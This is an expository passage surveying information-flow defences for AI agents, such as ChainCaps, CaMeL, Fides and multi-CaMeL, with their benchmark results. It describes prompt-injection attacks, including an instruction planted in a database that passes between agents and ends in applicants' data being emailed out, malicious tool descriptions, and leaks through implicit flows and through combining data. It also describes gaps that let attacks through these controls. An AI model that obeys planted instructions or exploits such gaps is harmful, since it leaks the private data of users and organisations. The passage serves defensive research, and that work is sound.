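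Denning's lattice could not give a user with a fixed label access to either of two lists but not both. The Chinese Wall can do this because the consultant's label changes with what she reads. Sandhu notes in *The Chinese Wall Lattice* that it needs "some kind of dynamic labelling".

Restricting reads is not enough, because consultants can pass information through a shared client. Suppose one advises bank A and an oil company, and another advises bank B and the same oil company. If the first copies bank A's figures into the oil company's files, the second can read them there, although neither consultant has opened a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore restricted writing too. Kessler (1992) writes in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that Brewer and Nash's model lets a subject write to only one object, and only early on. Kessler's version relaxes this restriction and adds new conflicts of interest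 to stop the indirect flow.

A similar rule could let an agent send messages outside the company until it reads private data. In the earlier example with twenty tools, the closure check refused the whole set, but this history rule would allow the 69 per cent of five-call sequences in which the agent sends nothing after reading private data. Meta allows a version in which an agent first uses the web, then permanently loses the ability to communicate when it turns to internal systems. But such a rule would also block harmless messages, such as a lunch invitation from an agent that has read a payslip.

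### The Dynamic Security Control Compositor

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, that combines an advance check with a history rule. Each tool has a written policy that states, among other things, how sensitive the tool's data can be (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted), whether the tool sends data outside the organisation and which network zones it may run in.

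Before a session starts, the Compositor merges the policies of all the requested tools by taking the strictest value of each setting, so adding a tool can never loosen the result. The Compositor checks the whole set because checking pairs can miss conflicts. For example, if three tools may run in zones {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, every pair shares a zone, but no zone is common to all three.

During the session, the Compositor records the most sensitive data the agent has opened. In one of the paper's walk-throughs, an agent queries employee salaries and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. The Compositor blocks the upload and ends the session.

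Schneider and colleagues tested the advance check on every pair and triple of 16 policies covering 32 tools. The default mode requires every tool to be cleared for the most sensitive data that any of them handles. A looser mode drops this requirement but still keeps data classified above Public away from tools that send data out.

| Combinations | Blocked in default mode | Blocked in looser mode |
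|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| 560 triples | 95.5% | 60.5% |

In both modes, the check rejects every combination of the email policy with another policy. This prevents the salary leak, but it also blocks every legitimate task that needs both email and a tool under a different policy. The rates depend on how the researchers spread their policies across the four levels, so another company's rates could be very different.

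Schneider and colleagues illustrated the history rule with three walk-throughs but did not test it against live attacks. Under the paper's rules, the agent in the salary walk-through should never have started, because its database tool is rated Confidential and its upload tool sends data out. The history rule would matter more when a tool rated Public opens something more sensitive than its rating.

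They defend over-blocking on the grounds that an owner can notice and correct a wrongly blocked task, but nobody can undo a leak. This is reasonable if someone has time to refine the policies. But Adam, Lu and colleagues expect users to switch off blanket restrictions quickly to get their work done (*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, 2026).

### ChainCaps

ChainCaps, the system proposed by Jiang and colleagues, gives every value a budget, which is the set of sinks it may still reach. Unlike a classification such as Confidential, a budget specifies where data may go. Each entry combines an operation with a scope, such as writing to files in one folder or sending data to addresses that start with a given prefix.

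Each source has an initial budget. When a tool t combines values x₁, …, xₖ into a result y, the budget of the result is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ).

Pass(t) limits the outputs of tool t. It is set in the tool's manifest, a machine-readable description of what the tool does. Before any call with an outside effect, ChainCaps identifies the sink the call needs. It allows the call only if that sink is in the budget of every value that contributed to the call's arguments.

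In the salary case, suppose the summariser sets no limit of its own.

| Value | Budget |
|---|---|
| Salaries | {show to user} |
| Benchmarks | {show to user, email the list} |
| Summary | {show to user} ∩ {show to user, email the list} = {show to user} |

Sending the email requires the "email the list" permission, which is not in the summary's budget, so ChainCaps blocks it. The agent can still show the summary to the user.

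Jiang and colleagues prove a non-amplification theorem. If ChainCaps allows a call without declassification, every source that contributed to the call's arguments had the required sink in its initial budget. This follows from the formula, because a value straight from a source has that source's initial budget, and every later step takes an intersection, which can remove sinks but never add them. A derived value's budget therefore contains only sinks that were in the initial budget of every source behind it. However often an agent rewords or mixes the salary figures, the result never gains a sink that the spreadsheet lacked.

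The theorem does not cover harm from combining pieces of data that are each allowed to reach the same sink. If two values may both be published, the intersection of their permissions also allows publication. ChainCaps would therefore let one component publish *k* and another publish *h* XOR *k* if both had approval, even though together they reveal the secret bit *h*. Preventing this requires a record of what the recipient has already received, as in the Chinese Wall.

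ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers and cannot determine which parts of the context influenced the model's next call, so it intersects the budgets of everything that has entered the context and applies the result to every later call. This is a form of label creep. Once the agent has read the salaries, it cannot email the list at all unless someone authorises the message or the context is new. On difficult harmless tasks, these restrictions caused wrongful blocks in 45 per cent of cases, or 20 per cent when ChainCaps reset the context budget between tasks.

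In the main test, five models used real tools to attempt 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, three times each with ChainCaps and three times without it.

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
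| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The highest remaining rate was 4.8 per cent, or eight of 168 attack runs. The remaining failures mostly involved effects the proxy could not fully detect, such as when an agent writes a script to disk and runs it later, or passes data from one shell command to another. Adding more manifests would not fix this, because these steps happen below the level at which ChainCaps works.

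The results also depend on accurate manifests. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked 100 per cent of attacks with manifests written by experts, 90.9 per cent with those written from a checklist, and 27.3 per cent with naive ones. The naive manifests also let the agent complete only half of the harmless tasks. These percentages could come from a test with as few as eleven attacks, so the exact figures may not be reliable, but the gap between expert and naive manifests is large. Manifests can also go out of date, since tools often change after approval.

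### Are labels enough?

Jiang and colleagues argue that labels alone are not enough for this kind of policy. With m independent sinks, there are 2ᵐ possible sets of permitted sinks, so a system with one label per set needs 2ᵐ labels. A budget needs only m bits, one per sink. For ten sinks, that is 1,024 labels compared with ten bits.

But each of the 1,024 possible values of ten bits can serve as a label. If we let data flow from budget A to budget B whenever B contains no sink that A lacks, the budgets form a Denning lattice, in which the join of two budgets is their intersection. We can treat Pass(t) as the label of one more input, which makes the ChainCaps formula an ordinary join. Labels can therefore express the policy, and the argument shows only that naming each one separately would be awkward.

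Costa, Köpf and colleagues had already used this kind of label in Fides, a Microsoft agent system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). One of its labels is the set of people who may read a value, and combining two values intersects their sets, much as in Myers and Liskov's model. ChainCaps extends the idea from readers to other sinks, such as folders and commands, which is useful when writing policies.

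Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that richer label systems can encode many policies, but they compared ChainCaps with a simplified version of Fides that gives each value a single sensitivity level. On recorded runs of Claude Sonnet 4, ChainCaps blocked 58.9 per cent of attacks and the simplified version blocked 16.7 per cent. Because the simplified version left out Fides's sets of readers, the result is evidence against single-level labels but not against Fides itself.

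A similar disagreement arose over the Chinese Wall policy. Brewer and Nash claimed that the standard label-based model of the time could not represent their policy, but in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, Sandhu (1992) presented a lattice that could represent it.

### Keeping outside text away from the planner

ChainCaps lets the model read everything and then restricts its calls. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also restricts what the model can read while it plans. It uses two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. For the salary task, the program might be:

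```
pay = read_file("salaries")
rates = fetch_url("benchmarks")
text = quarantined_model("Summarise these", pay, rates)
send_email("distribution list", text)
```

A quarantined model, which has no tools, then writes the summary. Its output goes into the variable `text`, whose contents the privileged model never receives. A malicious instruction on the benchmarks page could corrupt the summary, but it could not add a fifth line to the program.

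This separation does not prevent the salary leak, because the plan is harmful even with no attacker. For such cases, CaMeL also tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy checks the tags before each call (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A policy that requires every recipient to be a permitted reader would stop the email. CaMeL's designers call the tags "capabilities", but they work as labels, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models them as labels.

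Fides also hides data from its planner, but only data that would make the label of the planner's context stricter. The planner can open a hidden value, but Fides then treats the whole context as untrusted or confidential, depending on the value's label. Costa and colleagues describe two main policies. One allows a call with real consequences only if no untrusted text influenced it. The other allows a call to send data only to people who may read that data.

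Fides was tested on AgentDojo, which combines 97 everyday tasks with a set of planted attacks. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against Fides. With policies, none succeeded against either. The policies also stopped legitimate work, as the completion rates with GPT-4o show.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, policies | Fides, policies |
|---|---|---|---|
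| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of these failures are intentional. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy on untrusted text forbids. Other failures happened because the model misused hidden values, and a stronger model made fewer such mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, Fides completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, up from 41 per cent.

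Fides would block the salary email if the company required it to satisfy both policies, but not if satisfying either one were enough. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires tools that send data to satisfy only one of the two. Under that rule the email would be allowed, because the agent would be sending it on the user's instructions and not because of untrusted text. Costa and colleagues reason that a release made in a trusted context is presumably intentional, but the user in the salary case did not intend to release restricted data. They wanted a summary and had not noticed that it would break a rule.

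### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks its policies against one call at a time, but some rules apply to the whole plan. For example, a security team might require its agent to close every incident ticket it opens. No single call breaks this rule, because the agent could still close the ticket later. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the complete program before any tool runs.

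CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite set of states, one for each point the program can reach, with links to the possible next steps. A model checker, software that examines every path through these states, then looks for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of the path and tries to write a better plan. For example, a rule might forbid the agent to disconnect a computer from the network without the incident team's approval. If a plan lacks the approval step, CaMeLoT can reject it before the agent starts to carry it out.

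The method assumes loops can repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects safe plans. It also needs a plan to examine, and most agents never write one because they choose each call after seeing the previous result.

### Protected agents that call one another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents protected by it are combined. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three such agents. A coordinating agent could ask a second agent to query a database and a third to send messages. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing the job applicants.

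1. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.
2. The database agent returned the data without its privileged model reading them.
3. The coordinating agent put the summary into a variable, also unread by its privileged model.
4. It then inserted the variable into a written request to the messaging agent.
5. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its program.

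Every agent followed its own rules, but untrusted text became a trusted instruction when it passed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, provided some user request makes the agents pass a tool's result on in a request to another agent.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions, which must not depend on any tool's output, and data, which is hidden from the receiving agent's privileged model. The data is sent with its labels, so the receiving agent can still apply its policies.

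The researchers tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2 per cent to zero is small, but every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents worked by crossing a boundary between agents.

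The extra protection also had little effect on task completion. On a different set of tasks, protecting each agent separately lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The researchers left CaMeL's data policies switched off throughout, so these results do not measure how well it stops leaks like the salary email.

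### Checking what a tool actually does

CaMeL and Fides trust the tools themselves. They are not designed to stop attacks that use a malicious tool description, like the one that exposed WhatsApp messages. ChainCaps likewise trusts its manifests.

A prototype from Adam and colleagues at Brown University checks tools by analysing their code. In one example, a tool described as writing a file also sends usage statistics over the network. The analysis finds both effects and lists them in a summary, which the agent's software compares with the user's policy before each call.

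Code analysis cannot predict which file a tool will write to when the file name arrives with the call. Developers therefore have to wrap each sensitive operation in a small sandbox, which receives limits for that call. A second analysis checks that they have wrapped every such operation and passed the limits on unchanged. A full version would also need proof that the server is running the analysed code.

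The researchers replayed three recorded scenarios, each with an acceptable and a harmful version. The prototype made the right decision in all six cases, compared with five for code analysis alone and three for one fixed sandbox around the whole server.

In one scenario involving a chain of calls, a developer asked an agent to copy a settings file into a project and later to publish the project on GitHub. In the harmful version, the file contained a secret key. The prototype could hide that file from the publishing tool or cut off the tool's network access. However, the researchers supplied a policy that already took the key into account, so the prototype only enforced a decision about the chain and did not make it.

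The prototype also works only for tools written in Rust, and it cannot analyze the code behind shell commands or remote services. Its summaries could still help systems such as ChainCaps by exposing manifests that leave out an effect.

The table compares the five systems. Their results come from different tests and do not form a ranking.

| System | What it tracks | What it must trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
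| Compositor | Each tool's declared policy and the most sensitive data opened | Policies and data classifications | Blocked 42.5 or 79.2% of policy pairs, depending on mode |
| ChainCaps | The sinks each value may reach | Manifests, and that relevant calls pass through its proxy | Attack success of 0 to 4.8% |
| CaMeL | Each value's sources and readers | The user, the privileged model and the tools' code | Attack success of 0.2% with several agents and no data policies |
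| Fides | How trusted each value is and who may read it | The user, the planner, the tools and the data labels | No successful attacks with policies on |
| Brown University prototype | The effects in a tool's code and the limits on each call | The policy, the sandbox library and the machine running the tool | Right in six of six replayed cases |

### What still gets through

Even with accurate labels, Fides guarantees only explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy covers data that the agent copies or transforms, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues judge that preventing such implicit flows would be too restrictive, because the agent could hardly make any publicly visible call after reading a secret.

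CaMeL leaves a related gap. Untrusted data cannot add calls to the program, but it can determine which existing branch runs. If the program pays or rejects an invoice depending on its contents, an attacker who writes the invoice may be able to choose whether it is paid.

Fides lets a policy relax its rules for very short answers. The quarantined model can answer yes or no about a hidden value, and the planner may then use the answer, since one bit leaves little room for a malicious instruction. But a series of answers can carry more information than one, so such a policy also needs a limit on the number of questions.

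ChainCaps handles declassification with signed tokens. Each token works once, for one particular call and the data behind it, so an agent cannot reuse an old approval for a new message.

### Can a person approve the chain?

Many products leave such decisions to the user, one call at a time. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code runs read-only calls automatically and asks about the rest. Under a similar rule, the salary agent would ask only about the email. This is the right moment to stop the leak, but the user would see a paragraph and an address. They might not know that the figures were internal, or that some people on the list were not allowed to see them.

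A request to approve a single call can prevent a harm that depends on the sequence of calls if it includes information about the earlier ones. For example, it might read, "This text draws on the salary file, which nine of the 40 recipients may not see." Labels can supply both facts. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that future interfaces show this kind of information, but they have not built such an interface.

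Labels can also reduce the number of requests, because the software only has to ask when a call would break a policy. Kolluri and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini. They also tested their own agent, Prudentia, which adds knowledge of the policies to Fides so that the planner can avoid breaking them.

| Agent | Approvals needed for completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
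|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Fides | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Fewer requests should reduce the fatigue that leads people to approve them without reading. But the study assumed that people would always approve harmless calls and reject malicious ones, so it measured how often an agent interrupts its user, not how well users decide.

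Prudentia can also ask a user to endorse data instead of approving calls, so an email containing ten tasks can need one endorsement rather than ten approvals. This saves time, but a user who misses a malicious line in the email has in effect approved whatever the agent does because of it. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer the equivalent for secrecy, a general release of private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation.

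With CaMeL, a person could approve the whole program before it runs. The four-line program for the salary task names both the spreadsheet and the distribution list, so its reader sees them together, much as someone typing a shell command would. A reader who knows the company's rules could spot the problem. But approval works less well when the harm is spread over several programs. Someone who approved the publication of *k* last week would have little reason to object to *h* XOR *k* today.
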